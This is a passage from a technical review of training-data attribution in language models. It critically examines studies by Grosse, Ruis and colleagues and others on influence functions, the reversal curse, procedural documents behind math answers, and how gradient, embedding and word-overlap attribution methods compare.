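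The same model and query can yield lexical or thematic matches depending on which parameters the researcher includes, which affects any comparison between studies. Grosse and colleagues point out that much earlier work computed influence only for the final layer to save time. Such a study would probably find mostly lexical matches in a large model too. The size trend may also reflect a change in which layers produce the highest scores. If the middle layers account for a greater share of those scores in larger models, the overall ranking would become more abstract even if the middle layers of small models also favoured thematic matches. Repeating the ranking by thirds in all four models would test this.

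### Facts, quotations and word order

The trend is weakest where the answer has to contain particular words. For the inflation query, Grosse and colleagues show an economics lesson (score 0.122) for the smallest model and a page of quiz answers (score 0.055) for the largest. Both texts state that the Consumer Price Index is the most common measure of inflation. The researchers report that, for simple facts, the top 100 texts often contained the needed information at every model size. This is unsurprising, since a model can't work out the name of an index by reasoning and must have seen it in training.

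Model size made no difference for famous quotations. Grosse and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of six well-known passages, including the Gettysburg Address and the first line of *Anna Karenina*, and traced the continuations to training texts. In every model they investigated, the 100 most influential texts all contained nearly identical passages. They ran this test partly to check that their method could detect copying. Because it could, it is more informative that, apart from such passages, they found no clear case in which the assistant had copied a whole sentence or followed a paragraph's train of thought. They add that the model could have memorised texts in subtler ways that they would have missed.

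How abstract the influential training examples are depends on the query as well as the model. A large model can draw on exact wording for one answer and on a shared theme for another.

Even the largest model seems to lack one kind of abstraction. While tracing "The first President of the United States was George Washington", Grosse and colleagues noticed that the influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. They then wrote sentences about an invented country and computed how much each would influence the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", with only the name as the completion. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the office came first and the meaning stayed the same. Removing the name reduced the influence almost to zero.

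Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", also reduced the influence considerably, though not to zero. When the researchers deleted everything except the name, the remaining influence did not change, so it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" rather than from the statement that he was president. They found the same pattern with an invented substance, "gleem", and its ingredients.

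The results for translation were similar. For a query that gives an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 texts also put the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order within those texts reduced their influence by a factor of ten or more, though in their printed example it fell only about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

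They suggest that a model must represent the words it has already read in its lower layers and predict the next words in its upper layers. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would then change how the lower layers handle the name and how the upper layers predict the office. The query requires the model to predict the name from the office, and these changes don't help with that because the layers don't share parameters.

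When the Anthropic researchers published this result, they based it on influence scores alone and had not retrained a model to check it. Grosse said in his talk that later experiments had supported it. Other researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements in one order and tested it on the reverse order, and the correct answer was no more likely than chance, a failure now known as the reversal curse.

In the largest model, a training text can influence an answer in another language, but a text that states the same fact with the name and description in reverse order contributes nothing beyond the name. A person who knows that Pfaff was the first president of Astrobia can answer questions in either direction. Influence in the model therefore depends on more than shared wording, but it does not follow similarity of meaning as a reader would understand it.

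### How far the examples support the trend

Grosse and colleagues present many examples of the trend, but they do not measure abstraction numerically or plot it against model size. The comparison depends largely on which texts they show, and in several cases these were not the top-ranked ones. For the clips query, the friendship puzzle ranked second in the largest model, behind a trigonometry problem. For the smallest model, the researchers skipped five texts that mostly repeated tokens such as "add". The Java binary search ranked third, and they explain that they chose it to highlight an interesting case.

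The texts skipped for the largest model were still relevant. The trigonometry problem works through a calculation without mentioning friends or clips, so it is arguably a better example of abstraction than the one the paper presents. The two programs ranked above the binary search were a script for scoring tests and a sorting algorithm. They scored 0.018 and 0.016, against 0.015 for the binary search, and differences this small are weak evidence of which text matters most. A fair summary is that the top texts were programs with similar conditions and loops, and one of them happened to use the same method. The smallest model's top 100 also included real code, though it was less closely related to the query, so the contrast between the models is smaller than the strings of repeated letters make it look.

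A survey that Grosse and colleagues commissioned is a less selective source. For each of seven queries, crowdworkers read the six most influential texts for each model, summarised them and described how they related to the query. The published descriptions cover three of the four sizes, with 42 texts per model. The table counts the texts for which the worker saw no connection to the query.

| Query | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
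|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet fired without gravity | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Frodo and Mount Doom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measure of inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First US president | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Babysitter's wages | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary search | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Trade between modules | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 42 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The largest model does best, but results don't improve steadily with size. The 6.4-billion-parameter model has as many unrelated texts as the smallest. Some of its other matches are plainly based on shared words. One of its top texts for the inflation query is about the inflation of lava flows, and one for Mount Doom is a report on sports injuries that includes the nickname "Mount Doom".

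Two queries fit the trend badly. For the bullet query, the smallest model's top text contained the user's question word for word, but its other texts were about orbital mechanics, inertia and shooting in space, which match the query's theme. For the first president query, most of the smallest model's texts mentioned George Washington, while the largest model's top text was about the television series *Doctor Who*. The only connection the worker suggested was that the query and this text both mentioned a "first" of something. All the largest model's scores for this query were below 0.015, so its ranking may be mostly noise.

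Inflation, on the other hand, is less of an exception than the displayed texts suggest, because on the full lists size seems to matter even for this simple fact. For the smallest model, all six texts in the survey scored higher than the economics lesson that was displayed, but they presumably did not pass the researchers' filter for spurious matches. All six mentioned inflation, but only one is described as linking it to the Consumer Price Index. For the largest model, nearly all the texts are described as making that link.

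The survey has weaknesses. It counted any connection the workers found, not just abstract ones, and one worker counted the phrase "race to the bottom". The instructions said that the texts may have influenced a chatbot and that some connections might be subtle, which encouraged the workers to find something. One suggested that a program full of dollar signs might relate to the babysitter's pay in dollars. The workers also saw only influential texts, so the survey cannot show how many connections they would have found in randomly chosen ones.

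The filter could also affect the trend. For each text, Grosse and colleagues divided the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if one token has all the influence and 0.5 if four tokens share it equally. They treated a text as spurious if the ratio was above two thirds. This rule removes texts whose influence comes from a lexical match on one or two words. The published examples understate the trend if the rule removed more of these texts from the small model's list, and overstate it if it removed more from the large model's list. Counting the discarded texts at each model size would help to settle this.

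The token scores are also unreliable. Grosse and colleagues warn that a model may gather information from a whole passage at a single token, such as a punctuation mark. The filter could then discard a text with a relevant theme because one token appeared to have all the influence. For the query about water, their usual method highlighted the word "of", while an alternative method based on erasing tokens highlighted "water" and "hydrogen".

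The trend may have another explanation, which the study did not test and which is only an inference from how the scores work. Many of the answers came from an assistant larger than any of the four models, so the smallest model probably assigned them the lowest probability, especially their rarer words. Because the gradient depends on 1 − *p*, a few improbable words can dominate it. If the smallest model assigned very low probabilities to "Nickelback" and "ball-in-a-cup", the texts that most raise the probability of the answer would be ones that contain those words, whatever else they are about. A larger model that had recognized the joke would assign a higher probability to a Canadian band, so more of its gradient would come from the rest of the answer.

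On this view, the smallest model might show more thematic matches if researchers traced answers it was likely to give. The explanation fits the parody better than the arithmetic, where the word "clips" already appears in the question and should not be very surprising in the answer. Even if it is right, small models may still learn words first and themes later. But the comparison would then partly measure how well each model predicts someone else's writing, and a small model trained for longer might look as abstract as a larger one.

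### A measurement that would settle the question

A better test would use models of several sizes trained on the same published data. The two versions of Olmo 3 could provide a first comparison, although the larger is less than five times the size of the smaller. The researchers would fix the queries in advance, score the same random sample of texts for every model, and analyse the 100 highest-scoring texts for each query with and without the filter.

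The researchers could then measure abstraction itself by rewriting each influential text in two ways. One version would keep the theme or method but change the wording, and the other would keep the distinctive words but change the subject. They would divide each version's influence score by the original's. For example, if a text about Natalia's clips kept 80% of its influence after a change of wording and 10% after a change of subject, its influence would depend mainly on content, while the opposite result would point to wording. A third version with only trivial edits would show how much influence a text loses from rewriting alone. This method would extend the Astrobia experiment from a few invented sentences to real training texts, and it would take fairly little compute because each rewritten text needs only one new gradient.

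To separate the effect of model size from that of unfamiliar text, the researchers would have each model answer the same questions, then trace every answer in every model. If the share of influence that survives a change of wording rises with the size of the traced model, regardless of which model wrote the answer, the trend is due to size. If the rise disappears when they compare answers that are equally probable under each model, the original comparison mainly measured how unfamiliar the assistant's words were to the smaller models.

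## Procedural documents behind answers to mathematics questions

A model that solves a mathematics problem may be repeating a solution from its training data or using a method it has learned that also works on new numbers. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues looked for signs of each by comparing the documents that influence answers to mathematics questions with those that influence answers to factual questions. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model (7B) and a 35-billion-parameter model (35B) from Cohere's Command R series, both trained on the same data. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents containing about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

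Each model answered 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones. The reasoning questions came from tasks on which the model had answered at least 80 of 100 trial questions correctly. The 7B model got 20 two-step calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The 35B model got the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5*x* + 21 = 91. The prompts asked for step-by-step solutions, and the researchers traced the whole solution, not just the final number. They chose the factual questions so that each model answered half of them correctly, and 16 of them were the same for both models.

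A long solution usually has a much lower log-probability than a one-line fact, so a document can raise it by more. To make the scores comparable, Ruis and colleagues divided each one by the negative log-probability of the completion. For example, a document that raises the log-probability of an answer from −20 to −19.8 gets a score of 0.01 per nat.

### Questions that share influential documents

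Suppose that a web page about slopes helps the model answer the question about (1,2) and (3,8). If it helps because it shows the method, it should help with other points too, but if it helps because it contains that calculation, it should do little for other questions. Ruis and colleagues therefore computed the correlation between the scores for each pair of questions across all 5 million documents. The correlation is close to 1 if the documents that help with one question also help with the other, and close to 0 if the scores are unrelated.

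For slope questions in the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32. For pairs of factual questions, it was 0.06 in the 7B model and 0.03 in the 35B model. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. That share is about 10% for the slope questions and well under 1% for the factual ones. Ruis and colleagues emphasise that the correlations for reasoning are statistically significant, but their size is more informative, because with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.002 would pass the usual significance test.

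Correlations varied widely around the averages, and some pairs of reasoning questions reached 0.96. To count the pairs that stood out, the researchers set a threshold for each group, equal to the highest correlation between any question in the group and an unrelated query. For slopes in the 35B model, the threshold was 0.30. The table shows how many pairs within each group exceeded that group's threshold.

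| Questions | Model | Pairs above the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 63% |
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 73% |
| Arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 44% |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 18% |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.6% |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 | 0% |

Linear equations are the exception among the reasoning tasks, with an average correlation of only 0.16, which Ruis and colleagues attribute mostly to superficial similarity. They connect this result to the model's weaker ability to solve them, since it reached 80% accuracy only when they restricted the questions to those with a positive solution. The evidence for shared procedures therefore comes from slope questions in both models and arithmetic questions in the smaller one.

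### Control questions and the effect of formatting

The correlations might simply reflect similar wording rather than the shared method. Two slope questions use nearly the same words, and so do the model's solutions to them. Two factual questions, such as one about Mount Everest and one about houseflies, have much less in common.

To check, Ruis and colleagues wrote ten control queries for each model that resembled the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. One states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope. For the 7B model, this query's scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the slope questions, even though the model's answer to it explains that the slope is the change in *y* divided by the change in *x*. Sharing a subject and a definition was evidently not enough to produce a high correlation.

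But the controls do not rule out formatting as a cause of the correlation. The model's answer to the control query is a few short sentences, while its solutions to real slope questions list the points, state a formula, substitute the numbers and simplify. In one pair of slope questions with a correlation of 0.89, the solutions differ only in their numbers. In another pair, the solutions use the same method and both give −22, but one has fewer line breaks, and the correlation is 0.55. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that formatting accounts for some of the correlation.

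Formatting can also produce a fairly high correlation without any reasoning. Two control queries give the number of children on a bus or marbles in a jar, and the model only has to repeat it. Their correlation was 0.38, higher than the average for slope questions in the same model. The correlation was 0.63 for two factual questions, about the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva, apparently because both answers are short and end with a word in quotation marks.

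Ruis and colleagues argue that formatting can't be the whole explanation. They point to two control queries that have a correlation of 0.35 even though their answers look very different. One answer explains what a slope of 6 means, and the other says that there are two bananas on a tree. Neither query requires a calculation, so the pair shows that something other than formatting can produce a correlation, but it doesn't show that a mathematical method is responsible. Most of the agreement came from documents that made both answers less likely.

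Influence scores make the problem harder because the query gradient sums contributions from every token in the solution, and two solutions with the same layout share most of their tokens. A document that makes the phrase "substituting the values into the formula" more likely would score higher for both solutions, even if it has nothing to do with slopes.

A stricter control would vary the method and the layout separately. Finding a car's average speed between two times requires the same calculation as finding a slope, a difference divided by a difference, but the solution can use other words. The midpoint of two points requires a different calculation, but its solution could follow the layout of a slope solution line by line. If the scores for slope questions correlated more strongly with those for the speed question than with those for the midpoint question, the shared method would be a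 better explanation than the shared layout.

### Searching for the answers

The correlations show which questions share influential documents, but not what those documents contain. Ruis and colleagues therefore searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question, the top 0.01%, for its answer. For this search, they re-ranked the documents after dividing each score by the size of the document's gradient, because irrelevant documents with large gradients can score highly. They searched by keyword and also had Command R+, a larger Cohere model, read the documents and flag possible answers. They then checked the results by hand.

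For reasoning questions, they looked for the result of every step. They counted an answer as found even if the steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35B | 30% | 0% |

The 7.4% represents two questions, although two out of 40 would be 5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The contrast with factual questions is large either way. For the question about the world's tallest mountain, four of the seven most influential documents contained the answer, and the top one was a list of trivia that included almost the same question.

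For the arithmetic question (5 − 3) × 12, the second most influential document was a worksheet on the order of operations. The worksheet contains the step 5 − 3 = 2, so it could count as a source for part of the answer. But it was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, which suggests that its influence did not depend mainly on that step. By contrast, the trivia list was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions, including one about the largest ocean, whose answer is also on the list.

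Individual documents also tended to have less influence per nat on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and this influence varied less across reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason, while factual answers depend more on whether a few specific documents are in the sample. Influence was also higher and more variable for the control queries, which need neither recall nor reasoning, than for the reasoning questions.

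In the 35B model, however, the highest-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning drew on many documents and recall on a few. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need many exposures to a fact to memorise it, but they also warn that noise in the scores could explain the result.

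### Documents that show the method

Slope questions gave the clearest examples of procedural similarity. Ruis and colleagues searched each question's top 100 documents for ones that showed how to compute a slope from two points, in code or in equations. They found such documents for 16 of the 20 questions in the 7B model and for all 20 in the 35B model. Across both models, they found 20 different documents, 7 with code and 13 with equations.

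Code was also common among the influential documents in general. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with much programming content, was over-represented in the top 50 documents for reasoning questions by a factor of about 50 in the 7B model and 62 in the 35B model, relative to its share of the training data. Further down the ranking, between the top 5,000 and the top 50,000, other code appeared about twice as often as chance would predict for reasoning questions and about half as often for factual questions. Wikipedia was over-represented at the top of the factual rankings by a factor of five or six.

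Code spells out procedures exactly, but it is uncertain whether the models learn mathematical methods from it. Code was over-represented to a similar degree among the documents that made the solutions more likely and those that made them less likely, and Ruis and colleagues leave open what separates helpful code from harmful code. It was also over-represented for the control queries, which involve no calculation. Code may therefore strongly affect any answer with numbers and a regular layout, making it more or less likely. The slope programs are better evidence for a procedural connection because their content matches the calculation in the question.

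### Decisive documents outside the sample

Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample, so they note that the models may retrieve their solutions from documents so rare that the sample missed them. That would reverse their conclusion, and the slope programs and worksheets would then be the most influential documents in a relatively uninfluential set.

A sample can easily miss rare documents. If it contains one document in every thousand, and each solution depends on 100 decisive documents in the full data, the sample would include at least one of them for only about 6 of the 60 different reasoning questions. It would much more often include documents that state widely repeated facts.

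Ruis and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this explanation. First, the influential documents are plainly relevant, and the sample contains answers to many reasoning steps, but those answers don't rank highly. Second, the scores for questions of the same type are correlated. Third, the results do not hold for control queries that look similar but need no reasoning. The researchers add that a model is unlikely to depend on rare documents for something as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers.

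The most direct reply is that answers do appear at lower ranks, but this applies mainly to arithmetic. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents outside the top 500 that contained the answer to a step, but a complete answer for only one. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three such answers to steps. A document outside the top 500 can still rank high. For (5 + 4) × 2, a document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th, in the top 0.05% of the sample.

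The correlations and controls are weaker replies because they describe only the documents in the sample. A slope program could help a little with every slope question, and a rare document outside the sample could still help a lot with one of them. The argument about simple arithmetic is more persuasive, since sums with small numbers are common and a random sample should include many of them. Retrieval from rare documents therefore seems unlikely for the arithmetic questions but is harder to rule out for the slope questions, even though the slope questions provide the best examples of procedural similarity.

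### Later studies of mathematics and code

Later research supports some of these findings and limits others. One doubt is about the factual questions used for comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including that of Ruis and colleagues, did not check whether influential texts have the property that matters for the answer. They trained small models on Wikipedia and traced facts that each link two entities, such as France and its capital, Paris. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both.

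Most of the top texts for a fact therefore did not state it. Since the answer is usually missing even when the model is recalling a fact, its absence is weaker evidence that the model learned a procedure. Ruis and colleagues applied the same top-500 cut-off to both kinds of question, so the difference between them remains. But it may partly reflect how often each kind of answer appears in ordinary text, since many pages include the name of the tallest mountain and very few include the slope between (93,28) and (74,47).

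The connection between code and mathematics has held up better. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used influence functions on fine-tuning data, which Ruis and colleagues had left out. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of mathematics problems and programming tasks, then scored each training example by its influence on the average log-probability of 100 correct solutions. Mathematics examples had the most influence on mathematics, but many programming examples also scored highly. Likewise, mathematics examples helped with programming, especially difficult problems and those with symbols such as *x*.

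They also used the scores to revise the fine-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, and accuracy on a programming test rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain in mathematics amounts to three more correct answers.

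These results confirm that examples in one field can help in the other, but they do not show that a shared method is the reason. An average over 100 solutions does not show whether a particular program helps with the problems that need the same calculation. When Kou and colleagues divided the scores among individual tokens, the most influential were logical connecting words for mathematics and marks of syntax for code. A model could learn from such tokens how to set out a long solution without learning how to compute a slope.

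A more controlled experiment suggests that layout matters a great deal, at least in small models. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal parts web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms. Worked examples set out each step in the test's format, code traces and verbal descriptions showed the same kinds of calculation in other notations, and isolated facts gave single results such as 88 × 2 = 176. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training, so the models could not have copied the solutions.

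The researchers started from a checkpoint of the larger model that could solve 17 of 200 test problems. They continued its training from there several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. The table shows how many problems the model solved afterwards, averaged over three runs.

| Texts removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
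| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal descriptions | 144 |

Removing the worked examples did damage, but removing the code traces made little difference, even though both carry out calculations step by step. This suggests that the method wasn't all that mattered. Only the worked examples shared the test's format, so removing them took away practice with both the format and the method, and the experiment can't separate the two. Other tests point to the format. The trained models solved up to 99% of problems written in notations they had practised, but at most 2% of the same problems in plain English.

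This result limits the procedural account but does not contradict it. The models were far smaller than the 7B model, and the trend that Grosse and colleagues reported suggests that small models would depend on surface form. The result does show that a model can solve new problems and still depend on texts with the right layout, a possibility that the control queries did not rule out.

Lee and colleagues also found that code can help in a way that attribution may miss. They pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same amount of arithmetic training. The code-pretrained model solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Yet removing code traces during the arithmetic training did no more harm than removing texts at random. The earlier code had made the model learn arithmetic faster, and scores that cover only the arithmetic training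 would miss this effect. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar benefit from abstract, structured data that added as little as 0.1–0.3% to the training tokens.

### Differences between the 7B and 35B models

Ruis and colleagues' findings are mostly about how reasoning differs from recall and much less about how larger models differ from smaller ones, although they may look like further evidence that abstraction grows with model size.

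The share of factual questions whose answers appeared in the top 500 documents fell from 55% for the smaller model to 30% for the 35B model. This is weak evidence that the larger model depends less on texts that state the answer, because its factual questions were much more obscure. One was when the Beinecke Library opened, and a random sample of documents is less likely to contain that date than the height of Mount Everest. The researchers wanted each model to fail on half its questions, so the better model needed harder ones. The 16 factual questions that both models answered would allow a fairer comparison.

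The drop from two reasoning answers found for the 7B model to none for the 35B model is no more informative, because both answers were to arithmetic questions and the 35B model was given linear equations instead.

Only the slope questions were the same for both models. Documents showing the method appeared in the top 100 lists 38 times for the 7B model and 51 times for the 35B model. The 7B model's appearances came from 18 documents, while the 35B model's came from 8, each of which was listed for about six questions on average. This fits the idea that the larger model responds more consistently to the method and less to the particular numbers. It could also mean that the larger model sets out its solutions more uniformly, which would raise the overlap for the reasons already described.

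A broader count gives no clear sign that the larger model's influential texts were more procedural overall. Ruis and colleagues had Command R+ label how each of the top 500 documents related to each slope question. It applied the label for code that computes a slope between two points 1,633 times for the 7B model and 1,150 times for the 35B model. The label for superficial similarity was about equally common for the two models, at 2,222 and 2,291 uses. These labels are rough, since one of them was applied more times than there were question-document pairs.

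The larger model's rankings also contained more documents that looked irrelevant. For one slope question, the document ranked most influential was a timetable of a 1946 lunar eclipse. The researchers saw no such documents for the 7B model and do not know whether those for the larger model are errors or had a real influence.

Finally, Ruis and colleagues compared the two models' scores on the 36 prompts that both received and found an average correlation of only 0.02. They connect this to the trend towards abstraction because it suggests that the larger model draws on very different data. But models of the same size can differ just as much. When Lee and colleagues changed only the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the correlations between rankings of the same texts were between −0.01 and 0.09. Only broader patterns, such as the prominence of worked examples, carried over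 from run to run. Lee and colleagues used different models and a different attribution method, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a correlation near zero between two models is weak evidence that size caused the difference. A test across model sizes would therefore need several models of each size, and it should compare the kinds of document that rank highly, not the individual documents.

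## Gradient scores compared with word overlap and text embeddings

Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues both based their findings about abstraction on gradient scores. Other attribution methods often rank texts differently, so the similarity between a query and its top-ranked texts could come from the model or from the way researchers measure influence.

### Four sources of attribution scores

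Schoenegger and Roth distinguish four families of attribution methods, which use gradients, the model's internal states, external text embeddings or word overlap. Influence functions belong to the gradient family. Internal-state methods run the two texts being compared through the model and compare the numbers its layers produce, for example the last layer's output for the final token. Embedding methods make a similar comparison using a separate model.

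Word-overlap methods need no model. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "The slope is 3" and "The slope is 4" share three words out of five, so they score 0.6 even though they contradict each other. "Rise over run gives 3" agrees with the first sentence but scores only 0.125 against it, because the two share one word out of eight. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, gives rare words more weight, as TF-IDF does. It also adds less to the score for each further repetition of a word and adjusts for document length.

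For a fixed query, scores from word overlap and external embeddings do not depend on the model being traced, so only scores from the model's gradients or internal states can show a change with model size.

### How far the families agree

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods: four based on gradients, three on internal states, two on embeddings and three on word overlap. They fine-tuned seven Qwen, OLMo and Llama models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. The datasets covered general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. They compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

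One of their tests measures how often one method's scores predict which of two random documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Only methods from the same family consistently predicted each other's rankings with more than 75% accuracy. Across families, accuracy exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings, so no gradient method exceeded that level with any method outside its family.

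Even 65% overstates the agreement, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked every document in reverse order would get the maximum score. Rank correlation does take direction into account, and it was negligible between gradient and embedding scores.

The same feature of the test casts doubt on one of the study's conclusions. Influence functions and plain gradient products predicted each other's pairwise choices well, yet their average rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. But a full ranking is made up of these pairwise choices, so if one method predicts 75% of another's choices for a query, their Kendall rank correlation should be about 0.5 or −0.5. An average near zero suggests that the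 two methods agree on some queries and rank documents in roughly opposite orders on others.

The paper's abstract says that agreement across families depends on the task, but its results section calls this agreement largely invariant. The statistical analysis favours the second description, since the choice of dataset explained at most 1.4% of the variation in any measure of agreement, and the choice of model about 1%.

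The methods agreed on different kinds of documents depending on the task. Schoenegger and Roth read 60 sets of examples, comparing the five documents that each of two methods placed closest to a given document. For mathematics and code, the methods tended to agree on documents with the same structure, such as a solution broken into steps. For reading comprehension and facts, they tended to agree on documents with the same type of question. BM25 often picked up recurring prompt templates, such as an instruction to adopt a persona.

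Gradient methods often grouped documents that shared few keywords but had the same kind of completion. Some of these groups had little to do with theme or procedure. For example, refusals of unsafe requests appeared alongside statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date. In one coding example, the documents the gradient method chose shared a layout but had no clear connection to the problem. A text that ranks highly without sharing words with the query may therefore share only the query's format, which was also a concern with the slope solutions that Ruis and colleagues traced.

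### Whether agreement falls with model size

If larger models depended less on wording, their gradient scores should agree less with word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth did not set out to test this, but they found that patterns of agreement were stable across model sizes. This seems to count against the trend that Grosse and colleagues reported.

It is weak evidence, however, because agreement between gradients and word overlap was low overall and so could fall only a little. The statistical analysis also estimates a single shift for each model across all 66 pairs of methods. Only 12 of those pairs combine a gradient method with word overlap, so a fall in those pairs alone would be heavily diluted.

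Schoenegger and Roth would also have missed the change if most of it happens above 8 billion parameters. The Anthropic comparison extended to 52 billion, and its survey of crowdworkers found as many unrelated texts for the 6.4-billion-parameter model as for the 810-million-parameter one. Schoenegger and Roth also compared rankings of 1,000 random fine-tuning documents, whereas the claim about abstraction concerns the few highest-scoring texts among millions of pretraining texts. And they fine-tuned only small matrices added to the attention layers, the part of the network that both tracing studies left out.

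Some evidence about larger models comes from research outside attribution. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that internal representations match human concepts more closely as training compute grows. But they trained their models to represent labelled concepts, so the improvement may not occur in ordinary language models.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

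Which method is better depends on what a researcher wants to find, so comparing rankings can't settle it. The researcher may want texts that state an answer, meaning a reader could learn the answer from them, or texts that influence it, meaning that training on them changes the answer's probability. A text can do one without the other. For example, if a model has already been trained on thousands of pages that give the height of Mount Everest, training on one more will barely change the probability of that answer.

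Early research on fact tracing looked for texts that state the answer. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one model, mT5-base, on Wikipedia sentences with names blanked out. Each sentence had annotations listing the facts it expressed. The researchers then traced facts that the model had got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

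The measure of success was mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 on a question if its top-ranked text states the fact, 1/2 if the first such text comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.78, compared with at most 0.62 for gradients and 0.64 for internal states, even though the comparison favoured the two model-based methods, which had to rank only the correct sentences and about 300 others.

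The questions and the Wikipedia sentences shared many names, which helps BM25. The model may also have partly known some of the facts from pretraining, which weakens the gradients. To remove both effects, Akyürek and colleagues invented facts about entities with several spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and varied the wording of the relations between them. Gradient scores then ranked a correct text first every time, and 99.5% of their top ten texts were correct. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.88, and only 52% of its top ten were correct.

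*FASTTRACK* (2024) confirms that BM25 does much worse after paraphrasing. It also reports that TracIn, the gradient method Akyürek and colleagues used, missed training examples that contained the right fact but framed the question differently. Gradient scores depend less on shared words than BM25 does, but they still depend on how an example is framed.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured separately whether a passage states a fact and whether it influences the model's prediction of that fact. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and traced 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. Their gradient method, TrackStar, corrects for curvature and scales all gradients to the same length, so that long texts with large gradients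 do not fill the top of the ranking. They compressed the gradients enough to score every passage, rather than only a sample or those that passed a keyword filter.

Influence was measured by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average change for each method's top ten passages, in percentage points.

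| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Change in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko text embeddings | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11 |

BM25, which ranks passages by word overlap, was twice as good as the gradient-based method TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

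The extra step suits gradient methods, since a gradient predicts the effect of a small further change to the finished model. Using gradients does not guarantee success, though, because the plain dot product still failed. More seriously, the test does not measure what a passage taught the model earlier. For facts the model already answered correctly, TrackStar's sentences had about twice the effect of sentences stating the fact (0.69 points against 0.32). For facts it got wrong, TrackStar's sentences had only about 1.3 times the effect (1.42 against 1.10), although the gap in points was nearly as large. Part of TrackStar's relative advantage may therefore exist because the model has already learned what the other sentences say.

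### Influential texts that do not state the fact

For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. The rest included some irrelevant passages, such as a gaming podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

The passages that don't state the fact are related to it in different ways. For the person Disneyland is named after, the top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which is the same relation with different names. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage is about another man called Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model guesses from associations between names and places when it doesn't know the person. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage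 says that he was born in Amsterdam, from which a reader could guess Dutch.

Only some of these connections are abstract. The passage about the other Alemayehu shares little more than a first name with the query, so it is a lexical match that lacks the answer. Counting the influential texts that lack the answer, as Ruis and colleagues did for reasoning questions, therefore does not measure abstraction.

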